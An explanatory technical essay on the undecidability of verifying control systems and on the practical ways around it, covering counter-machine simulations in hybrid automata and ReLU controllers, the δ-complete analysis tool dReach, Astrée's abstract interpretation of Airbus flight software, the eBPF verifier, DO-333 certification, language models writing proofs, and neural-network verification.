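A two-counter machine goes on to the next line of its program unless it jumps or stops. Two counters are enough for any computation, because one can hold several numbers in the form 2ᵃ·3ᵇ·5ᶜ while the other is scratch space for multiplying and dividing. The halting problem for these machines is therefore undecidable.

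Without initialization, a few clocks and one variable z with two speeds can simulate such a machine. A clock c stores the count u as the value 2¹⁻ᵘ, so 2, 1, ½ and ¼ stand for 0, 1, 2 and 3. Each round lasts four minutes, and every clock returns to 0 when it reaches 4. To subtract one from a positive count, the automaton must double c. Let x be the value of c at the start of a round.

1. In the first round z runs at speed 2. After 4 − x minutes c returns to 0, and at that moment the automaton sets z to 0 as well. There are x minutes left, so the round ends with c = x and z = 2x.
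2. In the second round z keeps its value but runs at speed 1. It reaches 4 after 4 − 2x minutes, and the automaton then sets c to 0. There are 2x minutes left, so the round ends with c = 2x.

Halving works the same way with the two speeds exchanged, and z then triggers the reset at 8 instead of 4. The simulation depends on z keeping its value when it changes speed at the start of the second round, which initialization forbids.

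Henzinger and colleagues show that verification becomes undecidable if a variable can switch between any two different speeds, including 1 and 0. A variable with those two speeds is a stopwatch, which engineers use to limit the total time a heater is on. Dropping rectangularity by letting guards compare two variables also makes verification undecidable, even if the only variables are ordinary clocks and one clock that runs at a constant wrong speed.

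No variable in the doubling example ever exceeds 8. Henzinger and colleagues point out that their encoding uses the density of the real numbers, not their infinite extent. Limiting the temperature range of a tank therefore doesn't restore decidability.

Outside the decidable class, a search can still confirm that a bad state is reachable. The program HyTech computes the states that the automaton can reach in one step, two steps and so on, until it finds a bad state or finds no new states. For a safe system the search may never end, although it always ends for initialized rectangular automata whose permitted values are bounded.

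### A neural network that runs a counter machine

In those proofs, the plant's clocks perform most of the computation. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) moves the computation into the controller. The plant is trivial, since its new state is whatever the controller last sent. The controller is a neural network with no memory of its own. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, with fixed weights, and adds a constant. Except in the last layer, it then applies ReLU(y) = max(y, 0), which replaces a negative total with 0.

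The network has three inputs and three outputs: the number pc of the current line and the counters c0 and c1. One pass of the control loop carries out one instruction of a two-counter machine. For each line ℓ the network first needs a test that gives 1 if the machine is on that line and 0 otherwise:

```
a = ReLU(pc − ℓ + 1) − 2·ReLU(pc − ℓ) + ReLU(pc − ℓ − 1)
```

If pc = ℓ, this is 1 − 0 + 0 = 1. If pc = ℓ + 1, it is 2 − 2 + 0 = 0. If pc = ℓ + 2, it is 3 − 4 + 1 = 0, and it stays 0 for all later lines. If pc < ℓ, all three terms are 0. Schilling and Zimmermann build their test slightly differently, but it gives the same values for whole numbers.

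The instructions then become short formulas, in which a prime marks the new value. For an instruction on line ℓ that works on counter 0:

- INC(0): c0′ = c0 + a and pc′ = pc + a.
- DEC(0): c0′ = ReLU(c0 − a) and pc′ = pc + a.
- JZ(0, m): let z = ReLU(a − c0). Then pc′ = pc + a + (m − ℓ − 1)·z.

In the jump, z is 1 only if the machine is on line ℓ and c0 is 0. When z is 1, the new line number is ℓ + 1 + m − ℓ − 1 = m. If c0 is positive, z is 0 and the machine moves to the next line.

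The network evaluates the formulas for all lines at once. Only the current line's formula changes the inputs, and the others return them unchanged. A machine with k lines has k − 1 instructions besides STOP, so the last layer adds up their outputs and subtracts the inputs k − 2 times.

Take this machine:

```
0: INC(0)
1: JZ(0, 3)
2: JZ(1, 0)
3: STOP
```

Let a0, a1 and a2 be the tests for lines 0 to 2, and let z1 = ReLU(a1 − c0) and z2 = ReLU(a2 − c1). After the subtraction, the whole network computes

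```
pc′ = pc + a0 + a1 + a2 + z1 − 3·z2
c0′ = c0 + a0
c1′ = c1
```

Starting from zeros, it produces these states:

| Pass | pc | c0 | c1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Line 1 jumps to STOP if c0 is 0, but line 0 always raises c0 first. Line 2 jumps back to the start every time because c1 stays at 0. So c0 grows by one every three passes, and pc never reaches 3.

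Replacing INC(0) on line 0 with DEC(0) changes the second formula to c0′ = ReLU(c0 − a0). The first pass then leaves c0 at 0 and moves to line 1, and the second jumps to line 3. All three tests are 0 there, so the state no longer changes.

It is easy to see which version stops in this example, but no algorithm can tell for every such network whether it ever reaches the line with STOP, because that algorithm would also decide halting for every two-counter machine. This is true even with a trivial plant, whole-number weights and a single starting state.

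The networks of Schilling and Zimmermann have six hidden layers (the layers before the last) whatever machine they simulate, and only the width of the layers grows with the number of instructions. Schilling and Zimmermann also construct networks with a single hidden layer, which take seven passes per instruction and need more inputs and outputs. If the starting counter values may vary, one fixed network is enough for undecidability. It simulates a universal two-counter machine, which can run any program encoded in its counters, and no algorithm can decide from which starting values it reaches STOP.

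This construction uses counters that grow without limit, but capping the values isn't enough to make the question decidable here either. Schilling and Zimmermann mention an older result by Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag that the question is still undecidable when activations are capped at 1. Limiting the number of digits as well makes it decidable. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 2⁵³ gives 2⁵³ again, so c0 in the example would stop growing there. At a thousand passes a second, it would take more than 850,000 years to reach that value.

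A search can still confirm every violation if the plant is simple enough. A ReLU network turns a polyhedron, a set with flat faces, into a finite union of polyhedra. If the plant does the same, a verifier can compute exactly which states are possible after each pass and check whether any is bad. Schilling and Zimmermann prove that reachability is semi-decidable for a class of plants that includes those switching between finitely many linear laws of motion, which can describe adaptive cruise control.

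### Bounded horizons and enclosures

One way to avoid undecidability is to limit the number of passes. With the trivial plant, k passes through a network are equivalent to one pass through k consecutive copies of it. The single-pass question is decidable, though NP-complete, as Sälzer and Lange (2022) show in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*. Schilling's 2023 talk, *Reachability for neural-network control systems*, reports that the bounded problem is PSPACE-complete for decision-tree controllers and leaves the exact complexity for ReLU networks open.

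With continuous motion, a time limit alone may not be enough, because infinitely many jumps can fit into a finite time. For example, in the standard model of a bouncing ball, the ball bounces infinitely many times before it comes to rest. Verifiers therefore usually limit the number of jumps too.

Gao, Kong and colleagues (2014) write in *δ-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems* that bounded reachability is undecidable even for simple classes of hybrid automata. That can't be true of rectangular automata when both time and the number of jumps are limited, because the question is then a finite formula of linear arithmetic, which an algorithm can decide. But the problem is undecidable for plants whose motion involves arbitrary computable functions. Suppose the tank's highest temperature within the next hour is T. An algorithm can calculate T to any precision, but if the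 result keeps coming out as 95.000…, it may never determine whether T is exactly 95 or slightly less.

Even for particular functions, exact answers can depend on unsolved mathematics. *Verisig* (2018) treats networks that use the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function, instead of ReLU. Because the sigmoid solves a simple differential equation, such a network can be rewritten as a hybrid automaton and combined with the plant's. The paper proves that reachability is decidable for networks with one hidden layer, but its proof for deeper networks assumes Schanuel's conjecture, an open problem in number theory.

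Most tools avoid exact answers. They compute an enclosure, a set that certainly contains every reachable state and perhaps some others. If the enclosure misses the bad set, the system is safe. If they overlap, the warning may be a false alarm. (Interval analysis applies the same idea to the variables of a program.)

Suppose a tank's thermostat reads the temperature once a minute, switching the heater off at 90 or above and on at 80 or below. The temperature rises by at most 3 degrees a minute with the heater on and falls by at most 2 with it off. A reading just under 90 leaves the heater on for another minute, so the temperature may approach 93. A reading just over 80 leaves it off, so the temperature may fall almost to 78. By the same reasoning, a temperature between 78 and 93 stays in that range. The enclosure has therefore stopped growing, which proves that the tank never reaches 95, however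 long the system runs. If we knew only that the temperature rises by at most 6 degrees a minute, the enclosure would extend to 96 and the tool would raise an alarm.

This method succeeds only if the enclosure stays tight. Each step encloses the result of the previous step, so overestimation from early steps can grow until the enclosure reaches the bad set, even though the system is safe.

Verifying that a controller can reach a goal requires a set that may omit some states from which the goal is reachable but includes no others. An enclosure is unsuitable because it might include states from which the goal is out of reach. In *Goal-Reaching Control Synthesis for Neural Network Control Systems via Backward Reachability*, Zhang, Winn and colleagues (2025) compute the required set by working backwards from the goal. They represent a ReLU network as a finite union of constrained zonotopes, a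 type of polyhedron suited to such calculations, and use the resulting set to choose the control commands.

### Answers with a tolerance

Gao and colleagues keep the limits on time and jumps but change the question. Their procedure takes a positive number δ and returns one of two answers:

- "Safe": the system doesn't reach the bad set within the limits.
- "δ-unsafe": the system would reach the bad set if we loosened every condition in its description by δ.

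Loosening a constraint by δ turns "t ≥ 0" into "t ≥ −δ", and the guard x = 90 into "x is within δ of 90". The answer "safe" applies to the original system. The answer "δ-unsafe" means that the loosened system is unsafe, though the original may still be safe. In that case both answers are true, and the procedure may return either.

The overlap makes the problem decidable. In the earlier example, where the question is whether the highest temperature T reaches 95, an algorithm can calculate an approximation T* within δ/2 of T.

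1. If T* is less than 95 − δ/2, then T is less than 95, and "safe" is correct.
2. Otherwise T is at least 95 − δ, and "δ-unsafe" is correct.

The algorithm never has to find out whether T is exactly 95. Gao and colleagues prove that this works for hybrid automata whose motion uses any functions that a computer can approximate to arbitrary precision, including sines, exponentials and the solutions of most differential equations that engineers use. The variables must stay within bounds. In modes where the same starting point can lead to different motions, the permitted values must allow all of these motions or none.

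If a system is safe with some margin, repeatedly halving δ will eventually produce the answer "safe". But if arbitrarily small changes would make a safe system unsafe, the procedure may return "δ-unsafe" every time. Gao and colleagues argue that one should regard a system that is δ-unsafe for a reasonable δ as unsafe anyway, because no physical system can avoid slight disturbances.

Whether a value of δ is reasonable depends on how the model is written. The procedure loosens x ≥ 0 to x ≥ −δ, but it loosens the equivalent condition 1000·x ≥ 0 only to x ≥ −δ/1000. The same δ may also apply to degrees in one formula and to metres per second in another. An engineer who wants δ to represent a real tolerance has to scale every condition to match.

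The worst-case running time is still exponential. Gao and colleagues tested their tool, dReach, on models from medicine and robotics. A quadcopter model with up to three jumps took 13.8 seconds for a "δ-unsafe" answer and 2.8 seconds for a "safe" one, with δ = 0.01. A model of irregular heartbeat with eight modes and 23 jumps took 135 seconds, and a prostate cancer model with only two modes took about six minutes. On one system with just three variables, dReach didn't finish in a reasonable time because its enclosures for the differential equations grew too fast, but another tool, Flow\*, handled it efficiently.

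### Whether noise makes the theorems irrelevant

In the simulation with clocks, a count of 50 corresponds to a clock value of 2⁻⁴⁹ minutes, about a tenth of a trillionth of a second. Any real disturbance would wipe out that count. That makes the model unrealistic, but it doesn't prove that undecidability can't affect a real plant.

Verification can become more tractable if one assumes that small disturbances don't change the answer, but this depends on the exact definition of noise. Gao and colleagues credit Martin Fränzle's 1999 work as among the first to show such an improvement, and they cite a proof that a slightly different definition of robustness and noise brings none.

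One case shows the assumptions behind the optimistic conclusion. Suppose the plant moves in steps, its values stay within a fixed range, and its next state depends continuously on the present one, as it can with a ReLU controller. Suppose also that noise can shift each new state by up to δ in any direction. We can divide the range into small cells and draw an arrow from each cell to every cell the system might enter next. A computer can search this finite graph completely. If no path leads from a starting cell to a bad one, the noisy system is safe for unlimited time. If such a path exists and the cells are small enough, a system with twice the noise could follow it from cell to cell. An algorithm can therefore always answer either "safe with noise δ" or "unsafe with noise 2δ", up to the width of a cell at the edges of the starting and bad sets, without limiting how long the system runs.

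The fixed range is essential because a robot that can mark an unlimited floor has unlimited reliable memory, since noise does no harm as long as each mark stays legible. The argument also leaves a gap between δ and 2δ, so a design that is safe with noise δ but has little margin beyond that may still get the answer "unsafe".

For a plant that meets these conditions, noise makes the undecidable verification problem decidable, but solving it takes a lot of computation. If temperatures range from 0 to 127 degrees and each cell is a hundredth of a degree wide, each variable has 12,700 cells. Six such variables have about 4 × 10²⁴ combinations.

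## Restricting the program and accepting false alarms

A flight-control program can have 10,000 variables, so nobody can verify it by dividing its states into cells and searching them all. Automatic verification of such programs depends on programmers writing in a restricted style and on accepting a verifier that is sound but incomplete, which means it may raise false alarms. This approach is compatible with Rice's theorem, which rules out only a verifier that is right about every program.

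### Running a program on sets of values

The main technique for such verifiers is abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in the 1970s. It computes an enclosure for the program's variables in four steps:

1. Replace the value of each variable by a set that contains every value the variable might have. The simplest choice is an interval.
2. Run the program on these sets. At a test, run both branches, each with the values that lead into it, and then merge the results into one set.
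3. Repeat each loop until the sets stop growing. If they keep growing, widen them, which means enlarging them in jumps big enough to bring the process to an end.
4. Check every operation against the final sets. For example, raise an alarm at a division if the set for the divisor contains 0.

Take a filter that smooths a sensor signal:

```
x := 0
repeat forever:
    u := sensor reading between −1 and 1
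    x := 0.5·x + u
```

The interval for x starts at [0, 0]. Each pass halves it and adds [−1, 1], so the first three passes give [−1, 1], [−1.5, 1.5] and [−1.75, 1.75]. After n passes the upper end is 2 − 2¹⁻ⁿ, so the interval grows on every pass and never reaches its limit, [−2, 2].

The crudest form of widening replaces every growing bound with infinity. That ends the process but gives a useless result here, because half of infinity plus 1 is still infinite. *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues, 2007; first presented in 2003) describes a method that instead moves a growing bound to the next number on a fixed list. If the list is 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the bound 1.5 moves to 2. Another pass halves [−2, 2] to [−1, 1] and adds [−1, 1], which gives [−2, 2] again. The bounds have not grown, so [−2, 2] is an invariant.

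A coarser list works too. With 1, 10 and 100, the bound moves to 10, and the next pass gives [−6, 6]. This lies inside [−10, 10], so [−10, 10] is also an invariant. Further passes shrink it to [−6, 6], [−4, 4] and [−3, 3], which are all invariants, so the verifier may stop at any of them. For an assignment x := a·x + b, with 0 ≤ a < 1, Blanchet and colleagues show that x stays between −M and M if M is at least as large as both the absolute starting value of x and |b|/(1 − a). In the filter, |b| is at most 1 and a is 0.5, so M is 2.

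The verifier also has to allow for rounding. In exact arithmetic x never reaches 2, but in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic it reaches 2 on the 54th pass if u is always 1. A sound tool therefore rounds its lower bounds down and its upper bounds up.

Now add two lines to the end of the loop:

```
    y := x − x
    z := 1 / (y + 1)
```

The value of y is always 0, so the division is harmless. But interval arithmetic subtracts the highest possible value of x from the lowest, and the lowest from the highest, which gives [−4, 4] for y. The computed range for the divisor is then [−3, 5], which includes 0, so the verifier raises a false alarm. This happens because interval arithmetic doesn't track that x has the same value on both sides of the minus sign.

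*The ASTRÉE Analyzer*, by Cousot, Cousot and colleagues, mentions that mechanically generated programs contain the pattern "z := x; y := x − z", which amounts to computing x − x. Their tool records that z is a copy of x and simplifies y to 0. A rule for one pattern leaves other false alarms in place, but the tool only has to be precise on the programs that somebody wants to verify.

### Fitting a verifier to flight-control software

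Researchers at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris began work on Astrée, a tool that analyses C programs, in November 2001. It tries to prove that a program has no run-time errors, such as dividing by zero, reading past the end of an array, or producing a number too large for its variable. Monniaux and Miné, in *Verification of Control System Software*, recall that an arithmetic overflow led to the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. Engineers don't have to write a specification for such errors, because the C standard and the machine already define them.

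École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer* reports that in November 2003 the tool proved that the Airbus A340's primary flight-control software had no run-time errors. Analyzing the program's 132,000 lines of C took 80 minutes on an ordinary PC. From January 2004 the team extended Astrée to the A380's control software, which was still in development, and Airbus was using the tool by the end of that year, a few months before the aircraft first flew. Monniaux and Miné report that analyzing the A380's fly-by-wire code took 14 hours and produced no false alarms.

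An earlier version of the analyser had raised 1,200 false alarms on what was evidently the same 132,000-line program. Blanchet and colleagues reduced these to 11, and to 3 on some versions of the program. They refined the tool on a program that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so almost any alarm was likely to be false. They traced alarms to their causes and added a new kind of set, called an abstract domain, whenever the existing ones could not express the invariant they needed. The analysis stayed sound even if they were wrong to guess that an alarm was false, because a new domain still has to cover every possible value.

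One domain deals with counters. Intervals alone can't rule out that a counter rising by at most 1 per pass will eventually overflow. Astrée therefore compares the counter with a hidden clock that counts passes, and the user supplies the maximum number of passes. In Airbus's configuration that number was 3,600,000, or ten hours if a pass takes 10 milliseconds. The proof doesn't cover runs that exceed this limit.

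Another domain links Booleans to numbers. Suppose a program sets B to "x = 0" and, much later, divides by x if B is false. Tracking the possible values of B and x separately loses the connection, so Astrée keeps one set of values of x for each value of B. But the number of combinations doubles with each Boolean, and the analyzed program has thousands of Booleans. Blanchet and colleagues therefore link only small groups of variables. Groups with as many as 36 Booleans made the analysis far too slow, so the team settled on at most three per group.

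Filters that use their last two outputs needed the most mathematics. Let X be the latest output and Y the one before, and let each pass compute

X′ = aX − bY + t and Y′ = X,

where t comes from the input and lies between −T and T. Take a = 1, b = 0.5 and T = 1. If all we know is that X and Y lie between −M and M, then X′ may be as large as 1.5M + 1. That exceeds M however large M is, so no such interval is an invariant and the analysis ends at infinity.

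The filter is nevertheless stable, which can be proved with an ellipse. Define Q = X² − aXY + bY². If t is 0, substituting X′ and Y′ for X and Y gives exactly b·Q. Each pass therefore multiplies √Q by √b, and the input can add at most T. So √Q stays within a bound K if √b·K + T ≤ K, that is, if K ≥ T/(1 − √b). In the example K is about 3.41, and the points with √Q ≤ K form an ellipse on which X never exceeds 4.83. Blanchet and colleagues prove this for all filters with 0 < b < 1 and a² < 4b, and then correct the bound for rounding errors. Cousot and colleagues explain that straight-edged shapes fail because each pass rotates and shrinks the shape a little, and some corner always sticks out.

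The bounds don't have to be tight. In one example from Cousot and colleagues, a program limits how fast its output can change as it follows an input between −128 and 128. Astrée computes bounds of −261 and 261 for the output. That is about twice the true range but far too small to cause an overflow, so Astrée raises no alarm.

### What Airbus's engineers still had to do

In *Astrée*, the Airbus engineers Delmas and Souyris describe using the tool on another control program of about 200,000 lines. Each run took six hours of computing, and the first raised 467 alarms.

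Many of these alarms came from one small routine, SYNC, that the program used repeatedly. Astrée had widened its intervals too often there, so one copy of SYNC appeared to turn a range of a few thousand into one of about a million, and the next copy appeared to overflow. The engineers could not fix this themselves, so Astrée's developers added an option to widen less often, after which 327 alarms remained.

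Most of the remaining alarms came from a routine that looks up values in a table and interpolates between neighbouring entries. It divides by the difference between entry i + 1 and entry i, which is always greater than 1. Astrée had merged all possible values of i into one interval, so its analysis no longer recorded that the two entries were neighbours. The engineers added two lines that made Astrée analyse each value of i separately, which reduced the number of alarms to 11.

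At least one of the 11 alarms was a real error. The program read two hardware registers, checked that neither was too small, and then divided by their sum. But the division read both registers again, and a hardware register can change at any moment, so both might have dropped to 0 after the check. A test would reveal the failure only if that happened between the check and the division. Delmas and Souyris report that the number of alarms eventually reached zero.

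They investigated every alarm because wrongly dismissing one may hide others. After raising an alarm, Astrée continues only with the runs in which the error did not happen. For example, if x may be 0 and the program divides by x twice, Astrée raises an alarm only at the first division.

These results are good evidence that a sound verifier can work on large programs without false alarms. Cousot and colleagues report the same result for three programs, the largest with 400,000 lines. But all these results come from the tool's developers and its first big customer, and they cover only the kind of program the tool was built for. Delmas and Souyris warn that any change to a program may make the analysis too imprecise again, and the supplier then has to adapt the tool. Rice's theorem guarantees that Astrée will always raise an alarm on some safe programs, so in practice users need a maintenance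 contract with the supplier.

*Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*, a companion paper by Souyris and Delmas, states that the absence of run-time errors does not prove a program safe. Other tools have to establish that each pass finishes in time, that the program doesn't run out of memory, and that rounding errors don't spoil the results. Astrée also relies on its users to supply the range of each sensor reading. It doesn't check that the control law is the right one unless somebody writes the requirement into the program as an assertion that Astrée's domains can handle.

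The German company AbsInt has sold Astrée since 2009. Its page *Fast and sound static analysis* lists Airbus, the car-parts supplier Bosch and the nuclear company Framatome as users, and says that in 2008 the tool proved the absence of run-time errors in a version of the docking software for a European Space Agency cargo craft. The page is advertising, but its claim about Airbus has independent support. *Formalise to automate*, by Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues, describes a development process that Airbus was introducing on all its new avionics software projects, in which Astrée checks for run-time errors. AbsInt is still developing the tool, and *Astrée and RuleChecker Release 25.04* (2025) added support for the C++23 standard.

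### Writing programs that a tool can analyse

Astrée's success also depends on restrictions on the programs it analyzes. Cousot and colleagues exclude unbounded recursion, backward jumps and dynamic memory allocation (requesting memory while the program runs).

Rules like these predate Astrée in safety-critical programming. The best-known short list is Gerard Holzmann's *The Power of 10* (2006), which he wrote at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Three of its ten rules bear directly on decidability:

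- Every loop has a fixed upper limit on its number of repetitions, and a tool must be able to confirm the limit easily. The outer loop of a controller, which is meant to run forever, is exempt.
- No function calls itself, directly or through other functions.
- The program allocates no memory after it has started up.

The first two rules ensure that each pass of a controller ends after a bounded number of steps. The second also limits the memory nested function calls can use, and together with the third it fixes the program's total memory in advance. A program that follows all three can't contain the hidden, ever-growing computation that the undecidability proofs for robots require.

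That makes every question about such a controller decidable, but an exhaustive search over 10,000 variables is infeasible. The rules are more useful for simplifying the analysis. Without recursion, Astrée can treat every function call as if the function's code were written at that point. Without dynamic memory, each variable keeps its own place in memory, so the tool only has to assign it a set of values once.

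The rules also reject good programs. For example, a loop that searches a table for an entry that is certain to be there always ends, but it breaks the first rule unless the programmer sets a limit. The limit adds almost no overhead, and it stops the loop if the entry turns out to be missing.

A language can build the rules in. Lustre, which French researchers developed in the 1980s, describes a controller by equations between streams of values, with one value per pass. In Lustre the filter is a single line:

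```
x = 0.0 -> 0.5 * pre(x) + u
```

Here `pre(x)` is the value of x on the previous pass, and the arrow separates the first value from all later ones. The compiler turns the equations into one pass of a loop and reserves one memory cell for `pre(x)`. Lustre cannot express an unbounded search. Airbus's engineers specify their control programs in SCADE, an industrial descendant of Lustre, and generate most of the C code from it.

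Lustre's compiler must also make sure that no value depends on itself within a single pass. It rejects "x = x + 1" for this reason, but it also rejects this pair of equations, in which c is a Boolean input:

```
x = if c then y else 1
y = if c then 2 else x
```

Both values are 2 if c is true and 1 otherwise, so the equations always have exactly one solution. But the definitions of x and y refer to each other, and the compiler checks only for that.

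### A verifier for strangers' programs

An aircraft manufacturer can rewrite a program that its verification tool can't handle, but the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, has to check programs that other people wrote. Its eBPF mechanism lets users load small programs into the kernel, for example to filter network traffic. An error in one of these programs could crash or compromise the whole machine, so a verifier examines each program first and rejects any that it can't prove safe.

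The verifier follows the possible paths through the program and tracks a range of possible values for each register, which makes it a form of abstract interpretation. It stops after processing a million instructions. Until 2019 it rejected any program with a loop. It now accepts loops if it can follow them to their end within that limit, and the kernel also offers loop constructs with built-in bounds.

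Here is a safe fragment that it rejects. A buffer has 64 bytes, numbered 0 to 63, and `start` and `len` are numbers from outside:

```
if len < 1 or len > 64: stop
if start > 64 − len: stop
read byte number start + len − 1
```

The second test guarantees that `start + len` is at most 64, so the last line stays inside the buffer. But the verifier tracks the range of each variable separately, with `len` between 1 and 64 and `start` between 0 and 63, so it calculates that the byte number may be as high as 126. Astrée's octagon domain, which records limits on sums and differences of two variables, would prove the fragment safe. The kernel's verifier has no such domain, so the programmer computes the byte number first and compares it with 63 directly. The new test never fails and is there only so that the verifier will accept the program.

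False alarms matter less here than in Airbus's case, because the person who wants the kernel to load the program can also fix it. Unsoundness matters more, because some of the people who write these programs are attackers. At the Pwn2Own hacking contest in 2020, a contestant took control of the kernel by exploiting an error in the code the verifier used to calculate ranges, although the method it implemented was sound.

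### What aviation authorities accept as proof

Software on a commercial aircraft has to satisfy the standard DO-178C, which appeared in late 2011. For most of the history of DO-178C and its predecessors, testing was the main evidence that a program meets its requirements. The supplement DO-333 allows formal methods to replace part of the testing. Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, explain that DO-333 recognises three kinds of analysis: abstract interpretation, deductive proof, and model checking, which explores the states of a finite model.

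The standard asks for more than a successful proof. Testers have to measure how much of the program their tests have exercised, because code that no test reaches may point to a missing test or a missing requirement. That measurement makes no sense for a proof. DO-333 therefore requires evidence on four other points:

- The proof covers each requirement completely, and engineers have justified every assumption behind it, such as the range of a sensor.
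- The requirements specify an output for every input condition.
- No output depends on an input that the design doesn't mention.
- The program contains no code without a requirement behind it.

For the last point, DO-333 calls for non-formal review or analysis. Moy and Ledinot explain this by saying that computability theory makes any practical tool for finding superfluous code unsound, while DO-178C forbids unsound tools. This overstates the theory, which only rules out a perfect tool for all programs. Astrée is both sound and practical for one family of programs. The better explanation is that the sets of states computed by abstract interpretation may include states that never occur, so the tool may treat a line as reachable although no run reaches it. A sound search for run-time errors can tolerate this imprecision, but a search for dead code would miss the line.

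For a proof about C code to hold for the machine code that the aircraft runs, engineers must show that the compiler preserved what they proved. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that it does so. Its vendor, AbsInt, reports in *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* (2026) that the compiler was qualified at the start of 2026 for a computer on the ATR 42 and 72 airliners. According to AbsInt, this was the first time that a manufacturer could count the use of a compiler as certification evidence for critical avionics software.

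### Invariants that people supply

Astrée generates invariants automatically. The one for the main loop of the 132,000-line program filled a text file of more than 4.5 megabytes and contained over 80,000 conditions, so nobody could have written it by hand. But it covers only ranges and simple relations between variables. Proving that a function computes the right result still requires someone to specify that result.

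Airbus formally verifies individual functions in a process it calls unit proof. An engineer writes a contract for each function, with a precondition on its inputs and a postcondition on its outputs. A tool derives the logical conditions under which the code fulfils the contract and passes them to automatic provers. Moy and Ledinot report that unit proof replaced some of the tests for software on the A380, the A350 and the A400M military transport, with less effort overall.

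Brahmi and colleagues report that people still have to supply loop invariants, as well as hints for conditions that the provers can't settle alone. Airbus may choose between proof and testing for each function. Even so, Brahmi and colleagues wrote that completely formal development was not yet practical for most avionics software.

Abstract interpretation and deductive proof can be combined. At the aircraft manufacturer Dassault, engineers had to prove a few hundred range conditions about flight-control software. Moy and Ledinot report that abstract interpretation proved about 85 percent of them and deductive proof the rest. A person then needs to think only about the conditions that intervals alone cannot prove.

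### Invariants that language models supply

Language models can write invariants and hints. The models need not be reliable, because a separate program checks the proof. A bad suggestion wastes computing time, but it can't get an incorrect program approved if the checker is correct.

Bursuc and colleagues tested this in *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025) by giving models formal specifications and asking for programs with proofs in three languages. The models succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 percent in Verus, a tool for the programming language Rust, and 27 percent in Lean. Each language had its own set of tasks, so the percentages are not strictly comparable, but the order makes sense because an automatic prover handles most of the logic in Dafny and Verus. The model mainly has to supply invariants and hints, as Airbus's engineers do. In Lean, the model usually has to write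 much more of the proof. On an older set of Dafny tasks, where only the proof was missing, the best success rate had risen from 68 to 96 percent in about a year.

The figures show that the effort required for a proof, which has confined deductive methods to small parts of avionics software, is falling quickly. It is still unclear from them how much of Airbus's work a model could take over, because most of these tasks are short, self-contained programming exercises and none resembles a flight-control program with thousands of interacting variables.

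Using a language model to write proofs does not remove undecidability. A language model combined with a proof checker is itself a verifier, and it is sound if the checker is sound. The construction of `q`, the program that searches for its own certificate and misbehaves if it finds one, therefore applies to this pair as it does to any other sound verifier. A model also can't increase the number of programs that have a proof in a given formal system, because a program that tried all texts in order of length would eventually find every proof the model could write. The model's advantage is speed, since it finds some proofs within minutes that the exhaustive search would take longer than the age of the universe to reach.

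A checker offers less protection if the model also writes the specification. Suppose a function should limit a tank heater's power to between 0 and 100 percent and otherwise leave the requested value alone. A model might write the postcondition "the result is between 0 and 100". A function that always returns 0 can be proved to satisfy this, but it never heats the tank. In *VERINA* (2025), a set of 189 Lean tasks, Ye and colleagues found that the best model they tested wrote a specification that was neither too weak nor too strong in only 51 percent of cases. Later models may well do better, but the proof checker can't show whether they do, because it only checks the program against the specification. Somebody else has to check that the specification describes what the heater should do.

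## Controllers that contain a neural network

Airbus's engineers can rewrite code that Astrée can't analyse. Engineers have fewer options with a neural network, because training sets its weights and no single weight corresponds to a requirement. They can retrain the network, but then someone has to verify another large set of weights.

One-pass verification checks whether every input in a given range produces an output that satisfies a given condition. An algorithm can always decide this for ReLU networks, although the work may grow exponentially. Closed-loop verification checks whether the plant stays safe while the network repeatedly reads the plant's state and acts on it. This problem is undecidable, even for a trivial plant, if the plant must stay safe indefinitely.

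### Why one pass can be hard

A ReLU neuron is active if it passes on a positive total and inactive if it outputs 0. Once we fix which neurons are active, the network reduces to a linear formula, and a computer can quickly check whether any input that fits this pattern breaks the condition. A network with n neurons has at most 2ⁿ patterns, so checking them all answers the one-pass question. Deciding whether a violation exists is in the class NP, because a pattern that allows one is short evidence that can be checked quickly.

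Katz, Barrett and colleagues gave the first proof that the problem is NP-complete in *Reluplex* (2017). Schilling and Zimmermann note that Sälzer and Lange later repaired this proof, mainly in its treatment of real numbers. The idea is to turn a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle, known as 3-SAT, consists of clauses such as "a or not b or c", and asks whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause. Give the network one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, and let it compute two sums:

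- The first sum has a term for each clause. For the example it is ReLU(1 − a − (1 − b) − c). If every input is 0 or 1, this term is 1 when the clause is false and 0 when it is true.
- The second sum has a term a − ReLU(2a − 1) for each variable a. This term is 0 if a is 0 or 1, and positive in between.

The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes both sums 0, so a fast method for the one-pass question would solve every such puzzle quickly. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

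That describes the worst case. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of an annual contest between verification tools. One benchmark consists of 100 networks built from random puzzles with up to 100 variables, and four of the 13 tools solved all 100.

### Bounds first, then cases

Most of these tools combine bound propagation with branch-and-bound. Take the network

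y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1.

This is the absolute value of x, so y never exceeds 1. Suppose we want to prove that y is at most 1.5.

Bound propagation applies abstract interpretation to a network layer by layer. Interval bounds place each of the two neurons between 0 and 1, so the computed upper bound for y is 2, even though the two neurons can't both be active at once.

Branch-and-bound splits the problem wherever the bounds are too loose. If x is between 0 and 1, the second neuron is 0 and y is at most 1. If x is between −1 and 0, the first neuron is 0 and y is again at most 1. The two cases together prove the true bound.

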